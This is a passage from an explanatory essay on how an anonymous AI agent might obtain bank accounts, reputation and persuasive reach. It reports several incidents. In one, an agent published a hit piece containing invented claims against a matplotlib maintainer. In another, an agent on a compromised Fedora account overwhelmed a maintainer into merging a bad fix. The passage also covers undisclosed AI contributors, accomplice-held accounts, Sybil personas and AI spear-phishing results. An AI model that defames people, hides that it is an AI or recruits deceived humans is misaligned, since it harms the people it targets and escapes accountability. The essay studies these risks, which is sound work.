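The check now stops a larger share of attempts, but the number of false accounts has still quadrupled. A headline based on the stopped applications would report a tenfold rise in fraud. The success rate matters more to an agent that can make only one attempt, while the number of false accounts matters more to society. The bank cannot work out either figure from the number of attempts it stopped.

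Successful synthetic identities are particularly hard to count. The person is invented, so there is no impersonation victim to notice and complain, and banks may record the eventual loss as an ordinary unpaid debt. Even an accurate count would mostly cover people using AI tools, who can supply a real phone, a real address and their own judgement when something goes wrong. It would therefore be better evidence of how well the forgeries work than of what an agent could do alone.

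A false identity that passes one check can make the next one easier to pass. The American rule allows a bank to rely on another regulated institution's check of a customer they share, if the two have a contract and the other institution certifies its procedures every year. The CFATF edition suggests that, for riskier customers, a bank could require the first payment to come from an account in the customer's name at another bank with similar standards. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives little protection if the other bank has already accepted the false identity.

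Monitoring can catch some of the false accounts that the initial check missed. If a bank finds a fifth of its remaining false accounts each month, about 26% will survive for six months and about 7% for a year. Monitoring will hardly affect an agent that wants to pay one driver on the first day, but it will probably stop one that wants to run a payroll for a year. A CAPTCHA can't catch a mistake later, because it ends once the visitor has passed.

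### When a person opens the account for the agent

An agent doesn't need to forge anything if a real person will open an account and let the agent use it. That person could be a paid accomplice or somebody the agent has deceived. Their passport, face and credit history are real, so the bank's check would correctly confirm their identity. *RepliBench* lists human assistance, alongside better performance on the tasks that models still failed, as something that could soon make self-replication possible.

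The rules on hidden customers don't fit well when a person holds an account for an AI agent that has no principal. An EU bank must identify any other human being for whose benefit a customer is acting. A customer who holds an account for a criminal gang has to lie about that, but one who holds it for such an agent can truthfully say she is acting for no other human being. The bank might still notice transactions that don't fit her circumstances, such as a student suddenly paying 40 contractors a week. But it would be looking for signs of money laundering, and an agent's spending could look much like that of a small business.

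KYC checks can't establish that no AI is involved, but they give investigators a named person to question and perhaps hold liable, which makes it risky to open an account for an agent. If an accomplice sees a 10% chance of losing $20,000 in penalties and repayments, she should want at least $2,000 to cover the expected loss, a thousand times the illustrative $2 for a phone number. An operator who wanted many such accounts would also have to keep recruiting people, since a bank will notice if the same person keeps opening accounts.

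This deterrent works only on people who understand what they are doing. Somebody who thinks she is helping a new employer with its payments sees no risk, so she won't ask to be paid for taking one. If the agent disappears with the money, the police may find only an unwitting person who can't say who gave the instructions and has little money to repay the victims.

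## Reputation systems and the price of being new

Most people who deal with strangers online never see the other person's passport. The van driver is more likely to check the tenant's ratings on the site where he advertises. A reputation system like this attaches a record of past conduct to a lasting identifier and shows that record to future partners. An agent can gain standing this way even if nobody knows who is behind the account, but it has to build up the record first.

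### How a record keeps people honest

A reputation system needs a lasting identifier, such as a username. It also needs somebody to record, after each deal, how the holder behaved, and a site that shows this record to the next partner. Partners also have to offer better terms to people with good records, perhaps a higher price or a faster agreement. Otherwise, nobody would mind losing a good record.

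Let m be how much more a good reputation earns its holder each period than no reputation would. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the holder puts on the next period relative to this one. Someone who cheats makes a one-off gain now and loses m in every later period. The present value of that loss is δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ). Staying honest is at least as good as cheating if the gain from cheating is no larger than this.

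With m = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 90, so a seller will resist a temptation worth 80 but not one worth 100. If δ is only 0.5, the limit drops to 10. A seller who is impatient or expects to leave the market soon may have a lower δ. The formula also assumes that partners discover all cheating. If they discover only half, the expected loss at δ = 0.9 is 45 instead of 90.

### Why newcomers pay dues

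The limit of 90 holds only if a cheat can't start again under another name, and on most sites creating a new account takes minutes. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large number of players with finite lives who meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change identity whenever they like. In this model, a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation.

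The formula shows why the dues are necessary. Suppose a new name earns nothing extra for some number of periods and then earns the full 10. A cheat who starts again under a new name loses only the extra income they would have earned during the wait. The table shows the largest temptation an established trader will resist and how much a good name is worth to an honest newcomer who has to wait for it.

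| Waiting time for new names | Largest gain an established trader resists | Value of a name to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 1 period | 9 | 90 |
| 5 periods | 37 | 59 |
| 10 periods | 59 | 35 |
| 20 periods | 79 | 12 |
| None, but names can't be replaced | 90 | 100 |

If newcomers get full trust at once, cheaters lose nothing by cheating, so even a small gain can tempt them. A wait of ten periods deters most cheating, but honest newcomers lose about 65% of the value they would have had from a good reputation starting on the first day. This loss is the social cost in the paper's title.

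Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers immediately but shuts out honest ones who expect to earn little. The last row of the table shows why a free name that its holder can't replace would be better than either. Such a name needn't reveal its holder's identity. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They proposed giving each person one pseudonym at an in-person gathering, an early version of proof of personhood.

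The best-known measurement of the newcomer's penalty comes from eBay. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new identities. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for lots sold under the established name. On a $50 item, a new seller would give up about $4. A dishonest seller could keep the full $50 and send nothing, so the discount can't have been the only thing keeping newcomers honest. The penalty may well be larger where buyers have more to lose.

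### One party with many names

Reputation systems also depend on ratings coming from independent people. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that pass for independent people. If 10 real customers give a driver an average of three stars, 20 five-star ratings from fake customers raise his average to 4.3.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a system without a central authority to certify identities can practically never rule out one party posing as many. Even if every identity has to prove that it has its own computer, for example by solving a hard puzzle at the same moment as all the others, a party with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten people.

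A site can make ratings harder to fake by giving more weight to raters with good records. Each invented customer must then build a good record before its ratings carry much weight. This helps less when a language model can write for all the invented customers than when a person has to act out each one by hand.

### An agent that needs only one success

The threat of losing a good reputation only deters someone who plans to keep using it. An agent that wants the goods lift unlocked once, and will then abandon the account, puts no weight on the account's future, so its δ is zero and the limit is zero too. The only remaining deterrent is the dues required before it gets the chance to cheat.

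If dues total 50, an honest trader who then earns 10 per period recovers them in five periods, ignoring discounting. A cheat who expects a single prize of 20 will stay away, but one who expects 500 will pay the dues and still gain 450. Raising the dues above 500 would deter that cheat, but it would also deter nearly every honest newcomer. Dues therefore protect small transactions much better than they protect a rare, valuable target.

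How much an agent really pays depends on what the dues consist of:

- **Effort.** A community may expect useful work before it trusts a newcomer. Language models can make much of this work cheap.
- **Elapsed time.** No model can make a new account a year old by tomorrow. But a thousand accounts can age simultaneously, and software loses little by waiting, so this mainly stops people who haven't planned ahead.
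- **Other people's attention.** A newcomer may need an established member to examine its work. An agent can't manufacture that member's time, though it can use a lot of it up.

### Dues in open-source software

Open-source software illustrates this well, because strangers have always been able to earn trust there and much of the record is public. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request on the hosting site GitHub. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, then merge the change or close the request. Someone who gets many changes merged builds a visible record and may eventually get permission to alter the code directly.

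*Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*, a post on a developers' forum, quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that understanding a codebase and preparing a change used to take enough work to filter out many unqualified people. He says this filter was enough for his projects for more than 20 years. AI tools now let people produce plausible changes that they don't understand.

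Once effort no longer screens newcomers, maintainers have to do it themselves. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes filling with AI-written security reports that lack specific details. Extra submissions like these can crowd out honest newcomers. For example, a maintainer who can review 20 changes a week can handle 15, ten from known contributors and five from newcomers. If agents send another 45 and she still reviews known contributors first, she has ten reviews left for 50 changes from unknown accounts. An honest newcomer's chance of a review that week falls from certainty to one in five.

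### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent responded to a closed pull request by attacking the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who had closed it. Shambaugh is a volunteer on matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) explains that the project had been struggling with poor AI-generated contributions, so it had begun to require a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it.

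An agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request for a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request under the project's policy.

Another reason was that the agent had picked a task meant for beginners, labelled as a good first issue. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself, to give a beginner a way into the project. That effort helps the project if the beginner stays and learns, which he didn't expect of an agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged it from anybody.

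The agent then researched Shambaugh's contributions and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It speculated that he felt threatened and presented invented details as fact. It also linked to the post from the closed request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

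The agent didn't get its code merged, but Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with it, usually where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his own account of the dispute or the full discussion. This is one person's impression of a self-selected group of commenters, so it doesn't show how persuasive the post was in general. It does suggest that an account with hardly any record and almost nothing to lose can damage the reputation of someone with a real name and years of work to defend.

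He contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which published an article about the case containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica retracted the article, and the reporter apologised publicly. Readers knew whom to blame, and the publication wanted to win back their trust. The Shamblog argues that there was "no feedback mechanism" of this kind for the agent because nobody could trace it to a responsible person.

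Its operator eventually came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh quotes in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They gave it its own accounts and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack.

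The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone. The agent could edit this file, so it may have written some of the wording itself.

How far the agent acted alone remains uncertain. Willison notes that an operator could easily prompt an agent to do such a thing while staying in full control. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack coming eight hours in. The difference matters little for the reputation system, because in all three cases the responsible person stayed anonymous and could open another account.

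The operator switched between models from several companies, so the same username could have a different model behind it from one day to the next. A person's good record is useful because they will probably behave similarly in the future, but that inference is weaker for an agent whose owner can replace its model or rewrite its instructions without changing its name.

### Agents whose changes maintainers accepted

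Another agent, working under the name Kai Gritun, had more success. In early 2026 it opened pull requests in 95 repositories and got 23 changes accepted into 22 of them (about 23%). Many of the 95 repositories are important to the JavaScript and cloud software that other programs rely on. Its GitHub profile didn't say that it was an AI, and one developer found out only because the agent emailed him. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so the accepted changes may have served as references for a business.

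This case shows how an agent can earn a record from anyone willing to accept its work, then use it to pursue a goal that depends on one person. The agent didn't need any particular project to say yes, so a 23% success rate was enough. The 22 acceptances stay visible, and the agent can show them to a maintainer who would have ignored an empty profile. The 73 projects that accepted nothing are less likely to come up, so that maintainer should ask how many changes a newcomer proposed as well as how many other projects merged.

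An agent can also avoid having to build a reputation by using the account of someone who already has one. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to the contributor Nathan Giovannini about what looked like an unsupervised agent. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports and closed others with plausible but unhelpful comments. It had also proposed an incorrect fix to the Fedora installer and answered objections with generated arguments that, as Williamson wrote on the Fedora mailing list, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

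Giovannini replied that somebody had compromised his login details and that he wasn't behind the agent. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces his activity in the bug tracker back to at least 2016, long before such agents existed. The first suspicious action Williamson found was on 7 April, about seven weeks before he raised the alarm. Williamson also doubted that the new messages in Giovannini's name were really from him, because they didn't read like his earlier ones and pointed to a GitHub account that was an hour old. Giovannini's long record may have helped the agent be taken seriously, but it also let Williamson compare the new messages with older ones. In June, it was still unclear who controlled the account.

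Fedora's contributors then argued about whether to require two-factor authentication, which asks for a password and a second proof, such as a code from a device. Some experienced packagers had earlier threatened to leave if it became compulsory. One participant pointed out that the bug tracker used separate accounts and might not support it. Fedora could remove the account's privileges once it noticed the problem, but until then a password had protected the standing the account had built over ten years.

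### The xz backdoor as a precedent

The most patient known attempt to earn trust in open-source software predates agents of this kind. Starting in 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent useful changes to xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained xz largely by himself and had little time for it. Other accounts, possibly run by the same party, pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version containing a hidden way into certain servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the hidden access about a month later while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. Most widely used systems hadn't yet adopted the affected versions.

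Jia Tan's dues were more than two years of effort, time and attention. The honesty condition explains why this wasn't enough. A good name on a volunteer project earns its holder very little, while secret access to a large number of servers could be worth a fortune to a criminal group or a government. Most of the record was accurate, because the earlier changes were useful, but it didn't show how the account would be used once something much more valuable was within reach.

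An agent could now do much of the programming and correspondence that such a plan requires. It would still need the two years and a maintainer willing to hand over control. Finding such a maintainer may be easier than it seems, because those who most need help also have the least time to examine a helper. No agent is publicly known to have carried out a plan of this length, and people might notice its mistakes or its change of style long before the end, as Williamson did at Fedora.

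### How maintainers have responded

curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had paid for reports of security flaws since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways of stopping worthless AI-generated reports, which the Linux news site LWN describes. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He tried shaming them publicly, which worked to some degree. This is roughly what Friedman and Resnick would predict, since a ban costs little if a new name is free, while public shame can still hurt somebody who uses their own.

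In the end, curl announced that it would stop paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026 (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). Under the honesty condition, this lowers the gain from cheating instead of raising the cost of a new name, and it works even on people who don't care about their reputation at all. But it also takes money away from people who report real flaws, some of whom use AI. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A filter that blocked everything written with AI would have rejected those reports too.

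Hashimoto instead made standing harder to get. His tool *Vouch*, which he publishes on GitHub as mitchellh, lets a project require that somebody vouch for newcomers before they can take part in certain activities. Contributors can also denounce an account to block it. A new account starts without a voucher, so changing names no longer helps a cheat. The burden falls on honest programmers who don't know anybody in the project and can't easily get to know anybody until they can contribute.

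Projects can make it easier for newcomers to gain trust by pooling their lists of trusted contributors. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that a contributor trusted by one project then doesn't have to start from nothing at the next. But pooling also spreads mistakes. If each of 30 projects has an independent 3% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular agent, the chance that at least one does is about 60%, and the agent could then use that voucher at all 30. Requiring vouchers from two projects would cut the chance to about 23%, but would also make honest newcomers wait longer.

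Vouching probably works best against the flood of careless contributions that prompted it. It offers less protection from somebody like Jia Tan, whom a grateful maintainer would have vouched for.

### When the platform owns the record

A record has value only while the platform keeps showing it. In July 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company called HurumoAI, with AI agents as its executives, to investigate the role of agents at work. In August, he told its chief executive, an agent named Kyle Law, to create a LinkedIn profile. The agent filled the profile with a mixture of its actual work at HurumoAI and invented past events, according to Wired's *My AI Agent 'Cofounder' Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*. The only security check was a code sent to the agent's email address.

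The AI agent Kyle Law was poor at many of a chief executive's duties but very good at writing LinkedIn posts. It gained a following, and LinkedIn invited it to speak to the company's staff, then later banned it. Ratliff questions what LinkedIn means by "inauthentic engagement" when the site's own posting box offers to rewrite users' text with AI. The agent's following shows that regular posting can win an audience without an earlier record, though an audience may enjoy an AI executive's posts for their novelty. The following is not evidence that anyone would have hired Kyle Law or lent it money.

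LinkedIn could take all of this away with one decision, whatever the agent's followers thought of it. That makes a platform's ban much more powerful than one partner's distrust, but bans can also weaken the incentive to behave well. If the trader with m = 10 and δ = 0.9 also faces a 10% chance in each period that the platform closes its account however well it behaves, the effective weight on the next period falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the largest temptation the trader will resist falls from 90 to about 43. An agent that expects a ban merely for being an agent has less reason to protect its reputation and a stronger incentive to conceal that it is an agent.

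## How people respond to strangers and to declared AIs

An agent gains by hiding that it is an AI only if people treat a known AI worse than they treat an unknown human. Suppose the tenant's agent has a new account with no ratings and writes to its first van driver. He may delete the message unread. If he reads it, he has to decide whether to trust a tenant he has never met to pay him on Friday, and he might decide differently if he knew software had written the message. Psychologists disagree about how suspicious he is likely to be. Experiments can settle part of the question, though many study people who have already agreed to listen.

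### Two accounts of human wariness

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. People need to be wary mainly because others sometimes gain by misleading them. Mistakes alone would give little reason for wariness, since other people are wrong about as often as we are. Like Barnes, Sperber and colleagues reason from evolution: people could hardly have come to rely so heavily on each other's words unless they adjusted their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, extended the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which maintains that people are much harder to fool than most of us think.

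The communication researcher Timothy Levine takes nearly the opposite view in his truth-default theory. He holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that conflicts with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this a sensible habit, because most people are honest most of the time and believing them makes it easier to cooperate.

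An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to support the idea that people believe statements by default. Participants read sentences about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal marking each one as true or false. The researchers distracted some participants during the signal. Those participants later tended to remember false sentences as true, as though they had accepted each sentence first and needed a further step to reject it.

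Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice suspicious circumstances if they weren't already watching for them. They compare listening to walking through a crowd. We trust other pedestrians not to run into us, but we also keep track of them without thinking and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

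This objection brings the two accounts closer, since Levine also needs some low-level monitoring to explain how people notice that something is wrong. But they still predict different responses to an unknown agent. Suppose the agent offers the driver a job at the usual rate and says the tenant will pay on the day. If Levine is right, the driver will probably believe this, because nothing about it is odd. If Sperber and colleagues are right, he will discount the promise because he doesn't know who is making it, though he may take the job anyway if he has little to lose. Both accounts predict that he will be suspicious if the agent asks him for a deposit.

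On the vigilance account, it also matters whether the agent makes a bare claim or gives an argument. A driver can't check a stranger's promise to pay, but he can check an argument that the ring road will be quicker on Friday, whoever makes it. An agent without standing should therefore be better at persuading people with arguments than at getting them to take its word.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

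*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the arguments of AI systems with those of skilled, well-paid humans. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers measured shifts in opinion against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

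The strongest human group consisted of 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

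| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (several models) | – | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

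Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. That fits truth-default theory better than the idea that listeners are vigilant. But participants lost nothing by being wrong about a policy, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to make less effort when little depends on the answer. A driver deciding whether to lend a stranger his van might check more carefully.

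The fourth experiment measured what participants did as well as what they said. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per participant and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

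In all four experiments, the persuader started with a channel to the participant and a hearing, both of which an unknown agent would find difficult to get. Participants volunteered through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. The researchers' platform connected them to a persuader, and they had to stay for at least two exchanges. The analysis left out anyone who dropped out before the conversation or failed a check on whether they were engaging with it. In the four-factor model, the chances of getting a channel and a hearing were therefore both close to 1.

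The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI, so the results don't show how persuasive a declared AI would be. The human persuaders were also anonymous strangers, so they couldn't show a badge as a canvasser can, or draw on years of acquaintance as a friend can. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. They also expect authentication and verification systems to keep a persuasive AI from reaching some of its targets.

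### Calls and emails that nobody asked for

Outside a paid study, many people stop listening before they hear the argument, and most of those who hear it say no. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) describes a month of outbound calls by 79 human salespeople at a large European telecommunications firm. Only 5.5% of the 11,627 calls succeeded. Failed calls lasted nearly three minutes on average, so many people listened for a while and still didn't buy.

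People can hang up on an AI caller before answering a single question. The automated interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) tried to reach 104 adults, asking only that they answer a survey. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 (41%) hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey. With so few calls and no human interviewer for comparison, it's hard to say how much of this was due to the caller being an AI.

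Phishing trials give better figures for written messages. A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into clicking a link or revealing information, and a spear-phishing email is tailored to a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an early trial of AI-written spear-phishing emails, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for arbitrary phishing emails, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with human help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same rates. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

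A far larger trial found much lower rates. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 employees of one university. About 10% of those who got a personalised AI email clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a human or an AI had written them. A human researcher who spent seven minutes on each personalised email did best, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. But the AI's personalisation cost about $0.03 per email, or roughly $0.30 per click.

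The abstract's claim that personalisation almost triples the click rate probably overstates the effect. The AI could personalise emails only for employees with public information online. About 300 employees with such information got the generic AI email instead, and around 7% of them clicked. Comparing these similar groups suggests that personalisation raised the click rate by about half, but the estimate is rough because it rests on only about 20 clicks.

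Knowing more about someone didn't make the emails work better either. Employees with the most public information about them clicked on personalised emails about half as often as the rest. The emails to these employees reused slightly less of what the AI had gathered, and people with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited email. Stronger models might make better use of the information. Still, the result supports the claim that knowing about people is not enough to influence them.

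In the trial, the university's spam filter let the emails through by arrangement, which made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. But BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes behind the study, notes that the employees had received security training and knew about the exercise in advance, and that the researchers used only simple models. It predicts higher click rates in less controlled settings. Levine would expect a warning to make people suspicious, so the low rates don't count against truth-default theory. A missing click also doesn't prove distrust, since the employee may never have opened the email.

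An AI that is much more persuasive than a person can still have less influence if far fewer people are willing to talk to it. In the charity experiment, the AI raised about three times as much per conversation as a canvasser did. If people were less than about 31% as likely to start a conversation with the AI as with a canvasser, the canvasser would raise more from the same list of names. The AI could still do better by working through a much longer list, because the canvassers cost £140 an hour.

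### What changes when people know they face an AI

Disclosure can reduce people's willingness to deal with an AI by even more than that. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers got sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

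The customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its objective competence hadn't changed. Disclosure did less damage when it came later or when customers already had experience with AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, these were customers of a financial-services company, so they presumably knew the firm. Its name wasn't enough to make up for the caller being a machine.

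Telling people that AI wrote an argument made almost no difference to how much it persuaded them in one experiment. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label may therefore have reduced the arguments' effect, but probably by less than a fifth.

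Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the result isn't due to people overlooking it. Unlike participants overall, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" may also have helped, and a message from an unnamed agent on a removals site wouldn't include that word.

The two results are compatible because the people in them had different choices. Participants in the label experiment were there to read the argument, and they could judge it without relying on its author. Customers on a sales call could hang up, and anyone who buys a financial product depends on the seller long after the call ends. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people listen to an undeclared agent and ten of them do what it asks. If a label reduces the listeners to eight and a quarter of them still agree, the number who do what the agent asks falls by 80%, from ten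 to two, even though its argument is just as persuasive to those who hear it.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another experiment, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues caution that such ratings don't necessarily predict how much a message changes people's views.

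Familiarity with AI may also explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues did their experiment years before ChatGPT, while Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of participants who had talked to an AI adviser correctly identified it as one afterwards, and it persuaded 69% of those who did. It persuaded eight of the nine people who took it for a human, but nine is too few to tell whether the difference is real. A record of helpful advice made the AI adviser more persuasive, but didn't do the same for human advisers.

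People may care more about what an AI is trying to do than about whether it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in July 2026, which found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. Truth-default theory can explain this, because an intention to persuade suggests a motive to mislead, while the label "AI" gives people no particular reason to think a message is false.

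Disclosure can also harm the person who uses the AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less after that person admits to having used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. They found the same in a new experiment and a replication in 2026. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* explains that using AI makes someone's work seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. If the tenant tells the building manager that her agent wrote the message, he may wonder how much care she took over it. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail news readers were given about journalists' use of AI, and found that they don't react badly to every disclosure.

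Hiding the use of AI is also risky. The University of Arizona reports that people lose even more trust in someone whose AI use comes out later. Suppose the tenant would lose 10 units of trust by disclosing and 25 if she were exposed. Staying silent is better for her only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. An agent with a disposable account and no principal to embarrass can ignore this risk, so the penalty for disclosure falls mainly on honest users.

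### Opinions, small favours and costly acts

Wariness does little to stop an unknown AI from changing people's opinions once a conversation has started. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But the change mostly wears off. At a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that wants someone to hold an opinion on a particular day would have to reach them shortly beforehand or keep talking to them.

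When an agent asks for a small favour, getting people's attention is probably harder than overcoming their distrust. Clicking a link takes a second, and giving away part of a £1 bonus risks only that money. An agent can make up for refusals by asking more people, but it can't rely on the same person to help again. When participants in the charity experiment got another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the first conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

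There is less evidence on costly or risky acts. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their £1 donation as low-stakes and warn that the results may differ for large or recurring donations. The closest test here is sales calls. Human callers from a large firm failed to make a sale about 19 times out of 20, and in the 2019 experiment a chatbot lost about four fifths of its sales when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. AI callers may do better now that people are used to AI, but both accounts of wariness predict that people will be more careful when a mistake would harm them.

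Careful people can also look for evidence outside the conversation. The building manager would be blamed if he unlocked the goods lift for a burglar, so he has good reason to ring the tenant in flat 12 first. A more persuasive message might make him less inclined to ring, and an agent that posed as the tenant in a cloned voice might make the call seem unnecessary. If he does ring and she confirms the request, it will hardly matter to him that an AI wrote the original message.

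## Invented people and manufactured support

An agent without credibility of its own can write under a persona, an invented person presented as real, whose name, job and history give the listener reasons to believe the message. It can also run several personas that seem to agree with one another. The building manager can call the tenant to check whether a request is really hers, but when the sender is invented, there is no real person to call.

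### What a persona adds

Suppose the van driver gets a message from Marta, a nurse who is moving on Friday after her last night shift. The message doesn't prove that she'll pay, but unlike one from a blank account, it gives him an idea of who is asking and why she needs a van. It also suggests what she wants. In the cheap-talk models, a listener can believe a sender whose interests match his own, so an agent gains by inventing a sender whose interests seem to match. On a software project, for example, someone who claims to use the program appears to want it to work, as its maintainer does.

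The invented history is also as easy to state as a true one, so a listener who reasoned like the employer in Spence's model would ignore it. But few people check where a stranger works, and Levine's theory predicts that an ordinary life story won't make them suspicious.

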